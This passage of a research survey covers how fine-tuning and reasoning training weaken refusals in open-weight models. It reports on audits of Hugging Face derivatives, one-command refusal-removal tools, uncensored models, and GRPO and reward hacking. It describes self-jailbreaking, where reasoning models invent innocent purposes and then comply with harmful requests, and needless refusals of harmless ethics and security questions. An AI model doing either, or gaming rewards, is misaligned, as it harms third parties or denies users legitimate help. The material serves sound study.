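The two largest increases are misleading. Both Qwen models had learned to answer science questions with a single letter, and they often replied to harmful requests in the same way. Llama Guard flagged many of these replies as unsafe, although a single letter gives no help with a harmful request. The models had lost the ability to hold a conversation, and the classifier wrongly counted this as a loss of safety. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports a safety score for a fine-tuned model also report how coherent its answers are. They measure coherence with perplexity, which is how improbable a text is according to another language model.

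Even when a model's answers were coherent, the measured effect on safety depended on the test. After training on mathematics, the 8-billion-parameter Llama scored as safer on SORRY-Bench but less safe on a set of requests from BeaverTails. Researchers also disagree about whether longer training makes models less safe. Qi and colleagues found slightly fewer harmful answers after five passes through the training data than after one. Fraser and colleagues found that harm stayed level or rose, while Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that safety usually fell in the first pass or two and then recovered.

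Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. The effect usually looks small when a developer starts with a recent instruct model and trains it properly for a task, but nobody can predict how large it will be without testing the finished model.

### Testing what strangers upload

In all these experiments the researchers did the fine-tuning themselves, so learning about the derivatives that people share requires testing those models directly. *Code Red!* (Al-Kaswan, Deatc and colleagues, 2025) tested 70 publicly available models on 509 harmful programming requests, on subjects such as malware and copyright infringement. Some fine-tuned models did significantly worse than the models they came from. The researchers blame the design choices of the fine-tuned models' developers, which could mean carelessness or intent.

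Han and Takahashi (2026), of Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, have since published a broader audit in *Safety Direction Adapter*. They searched Hugging Face for fine-tunes and adapters of four small models and found 2,688. They kept the 1,298 whose description pages contained words related to fine-tuning or safety, then used a language model to check whether each page documented the task, the method, the training data and any safety-related intent or measures.

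| Starting model | Derivatives | Pages kept | Method documented | Safety documented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1,253 | 521 | 436 | 60 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 562 | 388 | 279 | 41 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 324 | 230 | 202 | 36 |
| DeepSeek R1 1.5B | 549 | 159 | 143 | 10 |
| Total | 2,688 | 1,298 | 1,060 | 147 |

Developers documented safety on 11 percent of the pages kept, or 5.5 percent of all derivatives. For the larger Llama 3.1 8B, they did so for 324 of 3,353 derivatives, or 9.7 percent. These are the most direct figures available on how often people who tune small open models consider safety at all.

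These counts are still rough. Some developers may do safety tuning without mentioning it, but a page that announces the removal of refusals also counts as documenting safety. Han and Takahashi mark one such derivative with a "Yes" in their list of models, so the number of developers who tried to make a model safer must be below 147.

### What the audit found

Han and Takahashi then chose a varied group of models and ran them through 15 public benchmarks. They favoured well-documented derivatives and deliberately included some whose developers had weakened the refusals, so the group is not a random sample. The table compares each small derivative with the maker's instruct model, in points out of 100. A negative number in the third column means the derivative complied with more harmful requests, and a negative number in the fourth means it refused more harmless ones.

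| Derivative | Purpose | Safety | Answering harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| *From Llama 3.2 1B* | | | |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Meta's base model, with no further tuning | −17.5 | +3.5 |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | Content safety | −14.2 | −0.8 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | Calling software functions | −5.7 | −1.7 |
| code-instruct | Writing code | −3.1 | +12.6 |
| CyberXP Agent | Assessing cyber threats | −2.0 | +10.3 |
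| Abliterated | Removal of refusals | −1.9 | −2.0 |
| APIGen-FC | Calling software functions | −1.1 | −0.9 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | General instructions | +6.2 | −0.5 |
| *From Qwen3 1.7B* | | | |
| Sushi-Coder | Competitive programming | −13.5 | −9.0 |
| hh_harmful | Instructions, on data labelled harmful | −2.7 | −18.6 |
| DynaGuard | Checking text against rules | +0.5 | −23.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC | Using software tools | +18.5 | −29.7 |

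The Llama derivatives lost 4.9 safety points on average, while the Qwen ones gained 0.7. Neither average is a good estimate of accidental damage.

Two rows produce most of the Llama figure. One is Meta's base model, which had no safety tuning to lose. The other, *Llama-3.2-1B-Aegis-SFT-DPO*, scored low even though its developer had tuned it specifically for safety. According to its model card, the developer started from the base model, so the derivative never had Meta's safety tuning either. Its safety score is 3.3 points better than the base model's.

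The training was also very light. The developer used 500 examples from an Nvidia safety data set, 400 for supervised fine-tuning and 100 for DPO, and finished in under an hour on a free Google GPU. From the settings on the model card, the supervised stage works out to about 100 updates, with the learning rate still rising toward its full value throughout. The DPO stage adds only about a dozen more. With easy methods widely available, someone with no budget could run the standard two-stage recipe on real safety data and publish the result as a content-safe model, even though Meta's own instruct model, which anyone could download, was safer.

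A third Llama derivative, code-instruct, probably also descends from the base model. Han and Takahashi measured how far the weights in one layer of each derivative differ from those of the instruct model. The difference is 18.3 percent for the base model, the Aegis derivative and code-instruct, and under 4 percent for all the others. Excluding these three and the derivative whose developer removed refusals on purpose leaves four that apparently began with Meta's safety tuning. They lost 0.6 points on average.

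The Qwen average understates the damage because it includes Qwen3-1.7B-FC, which refused far more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. The other three Qwen derivatives lost 5.2 points on average.

The audit's scores also warrant caution. Three language models voted on whether each answer was a refusal, and in a check of 275,966 answers they were unanimous 22.4 percent of the time, less than the 25 percent expected from three coin tosses. They classified as a refusal one answer that gave the date of Pikachu's first appearance. The derivative whose developer had set out to remove refusals lost only 1.9 points, which suggests that the measure is too blunt to register small changes. Every model in the audit also received an instruction to decline unsafe requests, so the scores may miss damage that would appear without one.

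The audit found a clearer decline in ability. In both families, the derivatives scored more than nine points below the instruct models on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

### Why safety tuning is fragile

These losses are usually explained by saying that alignment is shallow. *What is LLM alignment?*, IBM's introduction to the subject, states that behaviour a model learns only after pretraining "can be shallow and brittle" compared with what it learned before. Safety tuning trains the model to decline to use its knowledge of dangerous subjects but does not erase that knowledge, and later training can undo the habit of declining.

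One version of this account holds that safety tuning mostly affects the first few words of an answer. A reply that opens with an apology will nearly always continue as a refusal. Ordinary instruction data contain thousands of answers that start on the task immediately. Training on them could weaken the model's tendency to open with a refusal, even though none of the examples is about a harmful subject.

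Another version looks at patterns of activity inside the model that accompany refusals. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) tracked these patterns while tuning the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 Instruct on ten harmful examples. As training went on, harmful requests triggered the patterns less strongly, and the patterns themselves shifted. Asif and Amiri conclude that general forgetting does not fully explain the loss of refusals, because training directly disturbs the structure that produces them.

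They used harmful examples for this analysis, so it may not apply to accidental damage, and Han and Takahashi's measurements give some reason to doubt that it does. In Sushi-Coder, the pattern associated with refusals was almost identical to the one in Qwen's instruct model, yet Sushi-Coder lost 13.5 safety points. Across the 12 small derivatives, the change in this pattern was only weakly related to the overall decline in scores.

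### A repair that needs no training

Han and Takahashi also offer a way to repair derivatives without retraining them. They estimate the refusal pattern once, from the maker's instruct model, and store a small weight change that strengthens it. Anyone can then add this change to any derivative in the same family, and remove it if it does not help. Finding the pattern takes one or two minutes on a single data-centre GPU.

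The repair raised the Llama derivatives' average safety score by 8.5 points to 59.3, above the 55.8 of Meta's instruct model. It also raised their refusals of harmless requests by 2.1 points. The Qwen derivatives gained 3.5 points on safety. The trade-off was worse for larger models. Four derivatives of the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 gained 5.6 points on safety but lost 7.6 on answering harmless requests.

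The gain on the Llama panel also depends on which of the three judge models decides. It is 12.1 points with the largest judge alone and disappears with either of the others alone. RESTA, an older method, raised the Llama safety score by 5.9 points under the majority vote and made the derivatives slightly less likely to refuse harmless requests, so Han and Takahashi's repair is not clearly better. They advise organisations to test a derivative with and without the repair before releasing it. They also warn that the stored weight changes could help people who want to weaken refusals, and plan to review the risk of misuse before publishing any.

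### Retargeting: from deleted refusals to R1 1776

Like Qi and colleagues, the people who first made uncensored models in 2023 had noticed that a model's refusals depend on its training data, and they used this on purpose. In *Uncensored Models*, the developer Eric Hartford explains that models such as Alpaca and Vicuna learned to refuse because their training data came from OpenAI's models. To get a model without those refusals, hobbyists trained a base model on data that did not contain them.

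These early projects mostly removed limits. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity released *R1 1776*, a model with a narrower aim. It was based on DeepSeek's R1, published the month before, which reasoned about as well as the best closed models but avoided subjects that are politically sensitive in China or repeated the Chinese government's position on them. Perplexity trained R1 further to remove what it calls "Chinese Communist Party censorship" in the model card. According to eWeek, the name *R1 1776* stands for a commitment to freedom of information.

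Perplexity's reasons were partly commercial. Its staff wrote that they could not use R1's reasoning without first dealing with its bias. Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* gives the example of an investor who asks what would happen to Nvidia's share price if China invaded Taiwan, which a model cannot analyze well if it will not discuss Taiwan.

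To check the result, Perplexity assembled its own set of more than 1,000 questions on sensitive subjects in several languages. Human annotators and language models judged how likely the model was to evade a question or give an overly sanitised answer. Perplexity reports that the new model could engage with all of these subjects and matched the original R1 on mathematics and reasoning tests. The model card does not mention any test of whether R1 1776 still declined dangerous requests.

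Few others could have done this at the time. R1 has 671 billion parameters, which in the 16-bit format Perplexity published fill 17 data-centre GPUs with 80 GB each before any training begins. But the resulting model was easy to share. Other people have since made 11 fine-tunes and 12 compressed versions of R1 1776, and users downloaded R1 1776 itself about 57,000 times in one month.

Smaller models have since made political retargeting much cheaper. Han and Takahashi's audit includes a version of the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 that the developer Lazarus AI politically realigned with a LoRA adapter. It averaged 0.3 points higher than Qwen's instruct model across safety, cyber misuse, harmless requests and general ability. It also refused a test prompt to encourage teenagers to take drugs. Someone can apparently change a model's politics without making it noticeably more willing to help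 with harm.

### Who should set a model's values

Hartford writes that alignment is good for general purposes because it stops a model from explaining how to make drugs or bombs. But he objects that ChatGPT follows American popular culture and law and has a liberal and progressive bias, and that every model trained on its answers inherits these traits. He thinks people elsewhere, or with other politics, should be able to have a model that suits them.

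The claim that one model can inherit refusals from another is well supported, since Vicuna picked up its refusals from ChatGPT. Perplexity's case against DeepSeek is much the same as Hartford's against OpenAI, except that it objects to Chinese rather than American censorship.

Hartford also argues that built-in limits interfere with legitimate work. A novelist may need to write a convincing murderer, a nurse may need to know a drug's fatal dose, and a security consultant may have to write a fake phishing message to train a client's staff. Han and Takahashi's audit partly supports this complaint. On harmless requests that look dangerous, many of them about computer security, Meta's 1-billion-parameter instruct model scored 27 out of 100 and Qwen's 27-billion-parameter one scored 45. The unreliable judges and the instruction to decline unsafe requests probably lowered both scores, but even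 far fewer false refusals would be a nuisance to a security consultant.

Safety tests also contain judgements that Hartford's readers might dispute. Qi and colleagues took their harmful categories from Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies. SORRY-Bench covers terrorism and sexual crime, but it also counts medical, legal and financial advice from an unqualified source as potentially unsafe, so a fine-tuned model that tells a tenant whether to withhold rent could appear less safe than one that declines to answer. Some of the damage researchers record after fine-tuning may be a change that users would welcome.

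The main objection to Hartford is that misuse harms people other than the user. A novelist who reads something disturbing has chosen the risk, but a stranger who receives a threatening letter or loses their savings to a scam has not. User choice can justify letting users set the limits only when they are the ones who might get hurt. Hartford asked GPT-4 to write a reply and published it as *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*, which lists the risk of misuse as its first objection. He commented that both sides had some validity but that his own argument was stronger and "of course, correct".

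His defenders can answer that the law already holds people responsible for what they do with a tool, and that much of the dangerous information is available in libraries and online. This is reasonable for a small model that only repeats what a search engine would find, but less so as models become more capable, because a capable model can do work the user could not, such as finding a flaw in a particular company's software. Legal penalties also come after the harm is done, and by then the maker cannot recall the weights.

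Another answer is that limits can be placed outside the weights. A hospital could run an unrestricted model behind its own filters, letting doctors ask about fatal doses while blocking the same questions from the public. That would suit hospitals better than a single set of refusals for everyone. But filters do nothing about people who use the model without them, and the objection is about those people.

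Removing refusals does not make a model neutral, either. Reboot's *AI alignment is censorship* points out that companies also decide what to leave out of the pretraining data, often without explaining how, and that these decisions give a model values before any post-training starts. An uncensored derivative keeps those values. To make R1 1776, which Perplexity describes as "unbiased", the company's staff had to decide which subjects were sensitive and what a factual answer on each would be.

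The dispute would be much smaller if developers treated limits that protect other people separately from those that express a political or cultural preference. The Qwen derivative from Lazarus AI suggests that this is technically possible. Some limits, such as those on hate speech, would be hard to classify, but few people on either side want a model that helps people make bombs.

In practice the two kinds of limit often disappear together, because a typical uncensored model refuses neither political jokes nor dangerous requests. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Public facing censorship is safety theater* guesses that tens or even hundreds of millions of people distrust the limits set by large technology companies as politically biased, but offers no data and admits to some exaggeration. If the guess is even partly right, developers who add refusals on contested political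 questions give people a reason to download a derivative model that has lost the other refusals too.

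## 2025 to 2026: reinforcement learning returns in a simpler form

In 2024 most developers who tuned open models on preferences used DPO, which needs no reinforcement learning. From early 2025 many of them went back to reinforcement learning, although it is slower, needs more machines and fails in more ways. Simplicity alone therefore doesn't decide which methods spread.

Most of them chose group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which is simpler than PPO but more demanding than DPO. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024).

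### How GRPO works

Instead of training a value model to estimate what score to expect, as PPO does, GRPO has the model answer the same prompt several times and compares the results. DeepSeek used 64 answers per prompt in its first experiments and 16 for R1. A reward model or a program then gives each answer a reward r, and the software works out the answer's advantage, A:

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

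The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Every word in an answer gets the same advantage, so if a correct solution contains a clumsy step, the update reinforces that step too. GRPO keeps PPO's limit on the size of each update and its penalty for drifting from a reference model.

Suppose a model tries a mathematics problem four times and gets only the first and last attempts right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. If only the first attempt is right, the mean falls to 0.25, and the advantages become +1.73 for the right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. Training therefore reinforces a right answer more strongly when fewer of the attempts are right.

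If all four attempts are right, or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the group gives no training signal. GRPO therefore needs problems that the model solves some of the time. It can turn occasional success into regular success, but it has nothing to reinforce if the model never succeeds.

By the rule of thumb used earlier for PPO, dropping the value model saves 112 GB of memory for a 7-billion-parameter model. If a program also replaces the reward model, the total falls from 252 GB to 126 GB, the same as for DPO. GRPO still needs compute to generate new answers throughout training, as PPO does.

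GRPO spares developers the tuning and extra model that PPO needs, but it does not clearly learn better. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek compared the two on mathematics problems with a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did considerably worse with one setting at its default value, but came close to GRPO after careful tuning.

### Rewards that a program can check

DeepSeek's first GRPO experiments used a learned reward model. For R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, DeepSeek replaced it with rules. The model had to give its final answer to a mathematics problem in a set format, and a program compared it with the known answer. For programming problems, software ran the model's code against test cases. The model earned a second, equally weighted reward for putting its reasoning between the right markers.

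DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for these tasks because, during long training, a model tends to find answers that score well without being good, a problem known as reward hacking. Rules are harder to exploit but apply to fewer tasks. Even within mathematics, DeepSeek left out proofs because it could not reliably check them.

Harmlessness is hard to score with a program. A program can check whether a £1,200 deposit with 3 percent interest comes to £1,236, but not whether a tenant's letter is a firm complaint or a threat. A simple rule, such as rewarding answers that open with an apology, would teach the model to refuse everything.

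For the final R1, DeepSeek therefore went back to learned reward models for general behaviour. It trained one for helpfulness on 66,000 preference pairs and one for safety on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. It used them in only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning, because using them for longer risked reward hacking. That stage raised R1's AlpacaEval 2 score from 62.1 to 87.6 but its score on a mathematics competition only from 78.1 to 79.8.

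Work on checkable rewards for safety is at an early stage. *SAVeR²* (November 2026), which tries to design such rewards for reasoning models, reports no earlier work of this kind.

### How DeepSeek-R1 made the gain visible

GRPO attracted little attention at first. In *DeepSeekMath* it raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on competition problems from 46.8 to 51.7 percent, a modest gain. DeepSeek kept using it for its general models, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Tülu 3's final training stage also rewarded checkable answers, two months before R1.

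In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, the first prominent reasoning model, meaning one that writes out its working at length before it answers. OpenAI kept the weights private. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as o1, and published both the weights and an account of the training. R1-Zero began as a base model that solved 15.6 percent of problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students. After reinforcement learning alone, with no example solutions, it solved 77.9 percent, well above the average human competitor.

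Few others could have run that experiment, because training R1-Zero took about 5.3 million answers (10,400 steps of 512 each), some of them tens of thousands of words long. The model also had flaws that the rules did not penalise, such as switching between English and Chinese while reasoning.

Smaller copies of R1 soon followed. On 28 January, Hugging Face published a post on Open-R1, a project to reproduce R1 in the open. Other groups released SimpleRL-Zoo, a set of models trained on mathematics, and Code-R1, which was trained on programming problems. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) adapted the SimpleRL-Zoo recipe, using 16 data-centre GPUs for a 7-billion-parameter model and 64 for a 32-billion-parameter one. That was within reach of a company or a well-funded university, but it was far more hardware than the single gaming card that can run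 DPO with an adapter.

Many developers trained their models to imitate a reasoning model's written solutions instead of using reinforcement learning. DeepSeek made small versions of R1 this way, and another model, s1.1, needed only 1,000 examples. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu et al., 2025) points out that this supervised fine-tuning is simple and takes less computing power than any other way to produce a reasoning model. So reasoning models spread in 2025 partly through imitation, the method used earlier to make Alpaca and Vicuna.

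### Libraries and their download counts

Software gradually made GRPO easier to run. The documentation for Hugging Face's *TRL* lists a May 2025 post on a more efficient version of GRPO and a June post on generating answers and training on the same GPUs.

Version 1.0 followed on 31 March 2026. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026) reports that the library has more than 75 post-training methods and 3 million downloads a month. It divides the methods into a stable set, which the developers promise not to change without warning, and an experimental set. Supervised fine-tuning, DPO, GRPO and RLOO, a close relative of GRPO, are stable. PPO, the method the library was originally built for, is now experimental, and so are KTO and ORPO.

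The developers promote a method out of the experimental group when enough people use it to justify the work of maintaining it. PPO is in that group, which suggests that few people use it, that it takes a lot of work to maintain, or both. ORPO is there too, although it is at least as simple as DPO, which is further evidence that simplicity alone does not attract users.

The announcement also compares TRL with eight alternatives. Hugging Face made the judgements of infrastructure burden, so they are a competitor's view.

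| Library | Infrastructure burden | Package downloads a month | GitHub stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRL | Low | 3,000,000 | 17,800 |
| torchtune | Low | 370,900 | 5,700 |
| Tinker | Low (hosted service) | 363,300 | 3,000 |
| LLaMA-Factory | Low | 25,600 | 69,000 |
| OAT | Medium | 218 | 600 |
| OpenRLHF | High | 3,600 | 9,200 |
| PRIME-RL | High | Not available | 1,200 |
| PipelineRL | High | Not available | 400 |
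| veRL | Very high | 101,600 | 20,200 |

The three most downloaded packages all have a low burden, which fits the idea that simplicity drives adoption. An exception is veRL, which has the highest burden but gets more downloads than LLaMA-Factory and more stars than TRL. People probably use it because it works with very large models. Its developers have tested it on models with 671 billion parameters, the size of R1.

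Downloads are a poor measure of how many developers use a package. Automated systems can inflate the count, as with model downloads, while a company may lower it by installing a package once and sharing the copy among its staff. Two popular tools, Unsloth and Axolotl, are built on TRL, so people who install them usually download TRL too, perhaps without knowing it. LLaMA-Factory has nearly four times as many stars as TRL but fewer than a hundredth of the downloads. Torchtune was still getting more than 370,000 downloads a month after 11 months without a release.

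The totals also cover every method in a package, so installing TRL for supervised fine-tuning counts the same as installing it for GRPO. Hugging Face also acknowledges that most deployments are private.

### Hosted training

Tinker, a service from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, lets customers train models without their own GPUs. They write a training program on an ordinary computer, and the company runs the calculations. Tinker trains only LoRA adapters, but it can handle models too large for most customers to run themselves.

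Tinker spares customers the work of connecting machines and fitting a model into memory, but they still need to understand the method because they build the training loop from its basic operations. To reduce that need, Hugging Face's developers plan plain-language warnings that a beginner or an AI agent could act on, including one for groups whose rewards hardly vary.

A company that runs a hosted service can also inspect training data and close accounts, neither of which Meta or DeepSeek can do once someone has downloaded their weights. Whether this prevents misuse depends on how well the company checks. Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals using OpenAI's own hosted fine-tuning. If the model is open-weight, a customer who is turned away can also rent GPUs elsewhere and do the same training with a free library.

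### Advantage before simplicity

GRPO had been public for 11 months when R1 came out, and it was no simpler in February 2025 than a year earlier. Only two of Rogers's attributes had changed, relative advantage and observability. Developers could now see a large gain in mathematics and programming that DPO had not given them, and they could download the model and read its reasoning.

They accepted a more complex method to get that gain, and the tools that reduced the complexity came later, some of them because R1 created demand. A researcher who measured complexity only in 2026 would find GRPO fairly easy to use and might wrongly conclude that ease had made it popular, which is the mistake Rogers warned of.

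Simplicity seems to have mattered more in the choice among reinforcement learning algorithms. Well-tuned PPO could nearly match GRPO's performance, so developers had little reason not to choose GRPO, which was easier to use. DeepSeek's reputation after R1 may have mattered as much as simplicity. Stronger base models also helped, because GRPO can only improve a model that already solves some problems.

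Lambert lists four families of open models from the second half of 2025 that still used DPO or a variant, including Olmo 3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3. He suggests that most laboratories have the engineers to run methods that can produce better models, and calls DPO a path to a good model "but not to the best model". For a small team that wants a decent chatbot, the simpler method may still be the sensible choice.

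### What reasoning training does to refusals

People adopted GRPO for its advantage in mathematics and code, so its spread is not evidence that safety tuning has become more common. Several groups have measured how reasoning training affects a model's existing safety tuning.

Huang and colleagues gave 1,000 harmful requests to Qwen's 32-billion-parameter instruct model, and an automatic classifier judged 16.7 percent of the answers harmful. For three reasoning models of the same size and family, all trained to imitate written reasoning, the figures were 60.4 percent (s1.1), 50.7 percent (DeepSeek's small version of R1) and 29.5 percent (LIMO).

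Models trained on ChatGPT's conversations in 2023 picked up some of its refusals along with its style. Solutions to mathematics problems contain no refusals to copy, but that alone does not explain such large increases. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained base models on the same 20,480 mathematics problems, once with long reasoning and once with only the worked solutions. Safety fell much further when the reasoning was included.

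*Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) offers a partial explanation. Reasoning models often recognise a request as harmful, then supply an innocent purpose that the user never mentioned, such as research or fiction, and comply. On 313 harmful requests, models gave harmful answers less than 5 percent of the time before reasoning training and 60 to 95 percent of the time after it. Yong and Bach counted even mildly harmful answers, both before and after training. Reasoning of this kind accounted for roughly 20 to 60 percent of the harmful answers.

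It is less clear how much harm reinforcement learning does. Cho and colleagues tested models on five sets of harmful requests. On average, the share of harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards and rose by 24.8 points after supervised fine-tuning on reasoning. However, the models had different starting points, which these averages don't show. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers on the largest set, 1,000 requests from BeaverTails.

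| Starting model | Training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Math 7B, base | RL on mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 62.6 | 38.0 |
| Qwen2.5 Math 7B, base | RL on mathematics (GRPO) | 62.6 | 52.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | RL on mathematics (GRPO) | 26.1 | 28.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | RL on code (GRPO) | 14.3 | 14.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | RL on mathematics (GRPO) | 14.3 | 17.1 |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | RL on mathematics (GRPO) | 9.9 | 15.7 |
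| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | SFT on reasoning (OpenThinker) | 9.9 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | SFT on reasoning (s1.1) | 9.9 | 50.3 |

The large improvements came from a base model that had no safety tuning to lose. All three instruct models became slightly more harmful on this set after reinforcement learning, though the 32-billion-parameter one changed little on the other four sets. Supervised fine-tuning did much more damage to that 32-billion-parameter model, but the comparison is based on only two fine-tuned models.

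Cho and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for why reinforcement learning should be safe. Reinforcement learning makes successful lines of reasoning more likely. If a line's chance of solving a mathematics problem is unrelated to its safety, the overall share of safe answers stays the same. Yong and Bach's results cast doubt on that condition, because a model's habit of working at a problem until it finds an answer may both help with mathematics and weaken refusals. Some of the unsafe models in their study were trained with reinforcement learning alone.

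*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) reached a conclusion between the two. It compared reasoning models with matching instruct models on prompts that tend to draw out toxic text. The average toxicity score rose from 17.7 to 41.9 percent with supervised fine-tuning and to 31.4 percent with GRPO-style training. Stereotyping increased most in the GRPO models. The fine-tuned models also refused 82.7 percent of harmless questions about ethics, up from 0.5 percent, so reasoning training can produce needless refusals as well as remove useful ones.

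Further training can make reasoning models safer, but how much reasoning ability they lose depends on the method. Huang and colleagues trained s1.1 on 1,000 blunt refusals, which took ten minutes on eight GPUs. Harmful answers fell to 0.8 percent, but the model's average score on three reasoning tests fell from 63.4 to 32.5, lower than before it was trained to reason. Training on refusals with long reasoning lowered the score only to 56.3 but left 30.8 percent of answers harmful. *Beyond SFT* (2025) reports better results from reinforcement learning aimed at safety. This made a small version of R1 safer than any supervised method tested did, and the model scored 49.7 percent on graduate-level science questions, against 49.2 percent before the safety training.

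Preventing the damage to a model's safety takes less work than repairing it afterward. Yong and Bach added 50 examples of reasoning about safety to the 1,000 examples used for the 7-billion-parameter s1.1 and trained it again. The retrained model refused more than 95 percent of harmful requests and reasoned as well as before. Developers must know about the problem to add such examples, and many do not test for it. Kini and colleagues checked the technical reports of five families of open models for tests of safety, toxicity, stereotyping, privacy, ethics and robustness. The reports for Qwen3, DeepScaleR and s1 covered none of the six, and those for Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek's small versions of R1 covered only safety.

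## Late 2025 and 2026: one-command removal of refusals and the model-hub record

Reasoning training weakens refusals as a side effect, but people can also remove them from open weights on purpose, cheaply and without retraining. In November 2025, a free tool reduced the job to a single command. *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, by the AI security company 10a Labs (2026), reports that it previously took a working knowledge of a language model's internals.

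The tool is a better test of whether simplicity spreads a technique than DPO or GRPO was. DPO caught on alongside new preference data and a strong new base model, and GRPO caught on after R1 had shown a large gain in mathematics. The technique behind the tool had been public since 2024, and its result was still a model that refuses little. Of Rogers's five attributes, only complexity and trialability clearly changed. 10a Labs did not check whether the tool's models were also better than earlier ones, and better models would have given people a second reason to use it.

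### Before and after November 2025

10a Labs searched Hugging Face for uncensored models published between January 2024 and early March 2026. It found 17,727 candidate repositories by searching for keywords, some in Chinese and Japanese, and by going through 15 prolific accounts. It then used OpenAI's GPT-5 to sort them and reject 30 percent as irrelevant. The remaining 12,360 consist of 3,471 originals (models whose safety tuning somebody had deliberately weakened or removed), 8,164 compressed copies of such models, 547 blends of several models and 178 data sets.

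| | January 2024 to October 2025 | November 2025 to early March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New originals per month | About 89 | About 338 |
| Producers by the end of the period | About 640 | At least 1,055 |
| Share of originals made with the tool | None | 55.5% in November, 54% in early 2026 |

People published 132 originals made with the tool in its first month. Of the tool's users, 48.7 percent published one model and then stopped, compared with 69 to 75 percent of people who used fine-tuning methods. The real difference is probably larger, because the tool's users had at most four and a half months to publish a second model, while some of the others had two years.

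But someone who fine-tunes a model may stop after one because they need only one for their own use, not because they gave up. Running the same command on ten models, by contrast, takes little more effort than running it on one. The tool's users published an average of 4.6 models each, compared with 2.1 for people who fine-tuned on data without refusals. One of the tool's users covered 72 model families in 79 days.

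The tool accounts for only part of the increase. If its share stayed near 54 percent throughout, people were making about 155 originals a month by other means, well above the earlier average of 89. Some of these may be unlabelled products of the tool, because 21 percent of all originals have no sign of how they were made and another 17 percent are labelled with only the general technique. The average of 89 also covers 22 months, so if output was growing, the rate just before the tool appeared was higher. In November, people published about 106 originals without the tool. Monthly output roughly tripled from that figure and nearly quadrupled from the long-run average.

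10a Labs also credits the tool with increasing the number of producers from about 640 to 1,055, but its own figures support only part of this. The tool's 54 percent share of the later output is about 820 models, which implies about 180 users at an average of 4.6 models per user. More than 400 new producers appeared in the same months, so unless many of them used the tool without saying so, it does not account for most of the increase.

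### Other explanations for the rise

New base models could have caused some of the jump. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, tracked uncensored models on Hugging Face up to September 2025 and found that their number tended to rise after major releases, such as Llama 2 and Mistral's first model. Growth had slowed by the summer of 2025, which Sokhansanj links to a shortage of notable new base models.

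A new Qwen model probably did not set off the November surge, because it should also have sharply raised the Chinese share of new uncensored repositories. 10a Labs found that this share rose from 1 percent in early 2024 to 55 percent in the second quarter of 2025, but has since moved between 43 and 51 percent. Qwen derivatives of every kind also accumulated steadily in the first seven months of 2026, at 180 to 210 a day, according to a Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research. And the user who covered 72 families was clearly not waiting for one new release. That user's output suggests that the tool may have let people work through a backlog of existing models, in which case the rate may fall once they have finished.

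Growth of the whole hub explains less of the increase in uncensored models. Hugging Face reports that its number of models nearly doubled in 2025, to more than 2 million, so people uploaded about a million that year, or over 80,000 a month. theCUBE Research's *Open Models Are Becoming Infrastructure, Not Just Alternatives* reports that the number grew from 2.43 to 2.96 million between January and August 2026, or about 76,000 a month. Overall uploads therefore did not speed up when uncensored ones did. The average of 89 uncensored models a month goes back to 2024, when the hub was smaller, but even if their output had doubled every year, it would have reached only a little under 200 a month by early 2026.

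The measurement is the weakest point. GPT-5 sorted each repository once, and 10a Labs did not compare its decisions with human judgements. Constant errors would distort only the totals, but errors that changed over time could also distort the ratio between the two periods. If the tool's users label their models more consistently than earlier hobbyists did, the searches would have found a larger share of their models. The data also leave out models that their owners had already deleted, and owners had more time to delete older models.

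An outside count that doesn't rely on that classifier shows strong growth. Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered with this technique in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. The count doesn't separate growth before and after November 2025. But the tool very likely caused most of the increase, because it accounted for more than half of all new originals within a month and growth in the field had recently slowed.

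### How many altered models there are

Estimates of the total differ widely, mainly because researchers count different things. The highest comes from Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*. They linked 17,104 models on Hugging Face to their parents and training data, and trained a program on labelled examples to infer which models lacked safeguards.

| Source | Data up to | Models | What the figure covers |
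|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | 11,598 | Any model without safeguards, including 8,647 compressed copies |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | 8,608 | Repositories with labels such as "uncensored" or "roleplay", including compressed copies |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | 3,471 | Originals only (12,182 with copies and blends) |
| NPR | May 2026 | Over 6,000 | Models listed as altered with the technique that the tool automates |

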